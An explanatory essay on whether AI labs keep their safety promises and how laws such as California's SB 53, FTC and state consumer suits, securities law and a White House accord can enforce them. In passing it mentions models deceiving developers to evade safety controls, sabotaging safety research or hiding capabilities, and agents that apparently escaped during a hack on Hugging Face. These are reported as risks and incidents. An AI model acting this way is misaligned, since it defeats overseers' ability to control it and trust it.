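The ruling gives the government a way to penalize other suppliers besides Anthropic for holding to their own limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could use the law against any domestic provider whose restrictions conflict with the agencies' goals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection.

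No outsider had a legal right to make Anthropic keep its two limits, but the government had a legal power it could use to harm the company for keeping them. A lab considering similar limits now has to weigh the loss of one contract and the possible loss of every customer who wants to use its models in defense work. Google agreed to "any lawful government purpose" less than two months after Anthropic's designation. The designation may not have influenced Google's decision, but its lawyers must have noticed it.

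Anthropic kept this promise, by the strictest version of the test, because breaking it would have brought back billions of dollars. But the company could afford the loss, as it went public in November with the designation still in force. Refusing probably also helped it with employees and with customers who dislike military surveillance, though nobody has measured by how much. And it kept only two limits after agreeing to give up the rest. Even so, none of the other three pledges survived nearly as much pressure.

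### Why enforceable promises might look better than they are

Three of these four promises lapsed. Comparing them with the enforceable promises can't establish that enforcement makes companies keep their word, because companies largely choose which promises get legal force. A careful company would give legal force to the promises it expects to keep easily and leave the harder ones on its website.

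Legal force can seem to make companies keep their promises even when it makes no difference. For example, companies might make ten promises that are easy to keep and ten that are hard, and keep 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, with or without legal force. If they gave legal force to eight easy promises and two hard ones, they would keep about 76% of the enforceable group (7.2 + 0.4 out of 10) and about 34% of the other group (1.8 + 1.6 out of 10). Anyone who counted only the results would conclude that legal force had more than doubled the rate.

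Anthropic's own choices fit this pattern. It wrote the trustees' right to choose directors into its certificate of incorporation, where other parties would have to agree to a change. It put the commitment to pause, which could have cost far more in a single month, into a policy that its board could rewrite. There is also an innocent explanation. People writing a technical rule in 2023 knew they would get parts of it wrong, and they didn't want to need a stockholder vote to fix a badly chosen threshold. Hassabis makes a similar point about safety charters written years in advance. Under either explanation, a company would keep its most demanding promises easy to change.

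The bias can also make enforcement look weaker than it is, because outsiders with bargaining power insist on legal terms where they most expect a company to break its word. California and Delaware wanted a safety committee that could halt OpenAI's releases because they didn't want to rely on the company's goodwill. If enforceable promises come mostly from suspicious regulators, they will be harder to keep than average. There are too few cases to say which effect is larger.

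A fairer test would follow one promise before and after an outsider could enforce it, while its wording and the burden of keeping it stayed the same. New laws that let officials enforce the safety policies labs have already published come close to allowing this test, but a company can weaken its policy before the law takes effect.

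## Laws that let officials enforce a lab's own safety policy

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 as a unilateral pledge, which it could at first ignore or rewrite without answering to anyone. The framework sets out how the company grades the dangers of its models and which safeguards each grade requires. Since 1 January 2026, when the state law SB 53 took effect, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been able to penalize OpenAI for not following the framework. OpenAI had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In contrast, it had negotiated the conditions that Bonta obtained through his powers over charities.

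Legislators can attach a duty like this to almost any published promise. Older laws against misleading consumers and investors, though not written for AI, can have a similar effect.

### California's SB 53

The law covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that many. Only frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must have a safety framework, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

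These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a company's failure to follow its own framework as a violation, along with failing to publish required documents and making prohibited false statements.

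Only the attorney general can sue over these violations. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and far less for OpenAI or Google. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The California Legislature cut it in late amendments, one of which also excused false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

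The attorney general may also have trouble finding out about a breach. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, included outside audits, but SB 53 does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the summaries are confidential. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue a company that retaliates, which is its only private right to sue. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection. So Bonta would most likely learn of a breach from an employee, or from a campaign group that compared a company's framework with its other public documents.

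Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in danger. But the late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, so a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused neither. It might still have qualified under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its safety controls. OpenAI evidently saw a gap, because in August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organizations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

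A company can change its framework at any time without anyone's permission. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose Larch, the imaginary lab, has a framework that forbids it to release any model with strong hacking skills until outside experts have tested it. If Larch releases such a model without the tests and deletes the rule the next day, it has broken the law. If it deletes the rule the day before the release, it has a good argument that it broke nothing, even if it publishes the change three weeks later. Bonta could reply that the published version was still in force, and no court has considered the question.

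### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

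The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the safety report released with the model, it said the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

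OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety rule. A model that loses track of its task after an hour has fewer chances for sabotage than one that can work alone for a week. But the law requires a company to follow the framework it published, and OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy as late as the day before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made roughly this point. He didn't find the documents ambiguous, and he thought OpenAI was avoiding admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

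Courts sometimes interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Under SB 53, the company that wrote the rule would also pay the penalty for breaking it, so if the wording is ambiguous, the first principle would count against the company and the second in its favor.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but it has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and uses substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt, though a model can lead those rankings and still lack whatever OpenAI means by "long-range"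 autonomy. An attorney general would probably have to show that OpenAI's judgment was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that the company skipped a test.

Bonta's office, the California Department of Justice, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It has since said that it is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws in general. No penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public. Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI was about the Hugging Face attack and other testing incidents.

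A penalty would probably cost OpenAI less than delaying a popular coding model for a few weeks. If a court treated the release as a single violation, OpenAI would owe at most $1 million. Nolan writes that penalties could run into the millions, depending on how serious the noncompliance was and how long it lasted.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

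Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could only infer from public documents that the safeguards were missing, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has predicted that audits could also return in California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

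Congress could override all of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI and seeks a uniform national policy, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

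The EU's rules require companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever the companies have promised. Many of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice under which they write and follow a safety framework. The code is a way of showing that they comply with the law, so a company that cut half of its framework would still have the same legal duty.

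### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A promise can be deceptive even if no law required the company to make it.

Privacy policies show how this can work. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises to users about their data. Facebook settled by accepting a formal order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. Facebook had made the original promises unilaterally on its website, but a federal agency could enforce the order that replaced them.

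The method suits some AI promises better than others. If Larch advertises that it never sells to armies while secretly selling to one, it misleads its customers. If it announces a change of policy before signing the contract, it doesn't mislead them about anything after the announcement. The promise also has to matter to buyers. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for research on superhuman AI probably persuaded very few people to subscribe to ChatGPT, so it would be hard to argue that breaking the pledge deceived consumers.

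The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later the agency sent both companies formal demands for documents. The subjects included safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

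The demands run to more than 50 pages each and also cover marketing materials, and the agency intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relays reporting by Axios. The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told the public with their own records. Nothing made public so far indicates that it is checking whether they followed their published frameworks. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC hasn't said whether it has found any violations.

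States have similar laws and have used them faster. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks while marketing it to the public, including children. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, 100 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, a general deceptive-trade law could cost a lab far more than a law written specifically for labs.

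Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October over harm to ChatGPT's users, and Arizona also argues that OpenAI has drifted from its public-interest mission by putting commercial priorities ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arizona's argument resembles the complaint Elon Musk lost because he filed it too late, but Arizona doesn't have to show that it gave OpenAI money.

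Bonta's November suit comes closest to a case about a broken safety promise. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight. Anyone can compare that kind of assurance with the facts, but OpenAI's published rules about thresholds and autonomy leave much more room for argument.

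### Promises to investors

Once a company sells shares to the public, securities law can also apply to its statements about safety. People who buy in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after a fatal crash.

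Investors have a financial motive to sue, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Suppose Larch's prospectus states that outside experts test every model before release, and Larch skips the tests to beat a rival. If the model causes no trouble, the share price doesn't fall and investors have no loss to claim. If the model helps criminals shut down a power grid and the shares lose a third of their value, investors may recover some of their money from the company, but the people who lost their electricity get nothing from that lawsuit.

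Anthropic's original prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate or that it will identify every capability it should restrict. An investor who read that warning would find it hard to claim later that Anthropic had promised a safe model.

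But a warning doesn't excuse a false statement of fact. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors about the evaluators and would be taking a legal risk by quietly keeping them out. Anthropic has made no comparable promise to slow down.

### The White House accord

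On 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for SpaceX and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. They committed their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also calls for an external auditor and a board committee.

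The accord includes the outside check that California's legislators left out, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, and Trump said they were "morally" binding. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk annoying Trump, but he might not object much, since he has called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX".

The other laws could indirectly give the accord some force. If a signatory told its customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could treat this as deception. If it told investors the same thing, they might have a claim too. A company could avoid both risks by not mentioning an auditor.

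### Whether companies will promise less

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. He meant that OpenAI had no excuse for falling short. But his description also supports an objection to the law, which is that a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising very little. If each specific commitment could lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers will prefer vague ones.

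There is some evidence for this. In February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. That month, OpenAI announced an interpretation of its own framework that required extra safeguards for fewer models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, though a company might do that just to attract investors.

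None of these examples shows that the law was the cause. Google deleted its list of forbidden applications in February 2025 and Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards that May, both before SB 53 became law, so labs were evidently loosening their promises for other reasons. Anthropic blamed competition for its 2026 decision, and a possible $1 million penalty can't have mattered much compared with the cost of stopping work on new models. A public finding that it had broken the law would have been more embarrassing than the fine, so SB 53 might have contributed a little.

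OpenAI's request for a stronger law is evidence on the other side, but it isn't very strong. OpenAI made the request a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, when it had good reason to want to look responsible. A new legal duty would also bind its competitors, so OpenAI would lose less than if it made the same promise alone. A company can sincerely want stricter rules for everybody and still keep its own framework as loose as possible.

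Much will depend on how officials treat ambiguity. If Bonta decides that OpenAI's wording was too unclear to enforce, other companies will learn that unclear wording protects them. He could instead announce that he will read unclear passages as an ordinary reader would, which would give companies a reason to write exactly what they mean. He hasn't publicly done either.

Legislators can also limit the problem by deciding more of the content. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but leaves the thresholds to the company. The EU's approach makes it harder to escape a duty by promising less, though it relies on officials to judge whether a company has done enough about risks that even its own researchers don't fully understand. California's approach is partly meant to produce the evidence that officials would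 need for stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

SB 53 requires a company that materially weakens its framework to publish the new text and its reasons, which makes this kind of weakening easier to see. Anyone could compare the frameworks in force in December 2025 with the current ones, clause by clause, and count the specific commitments that became vaguer or disappeared. To separate the law's effect from that of competition, they would also need to know how quickly companies were loosening their frameworks before it passed.
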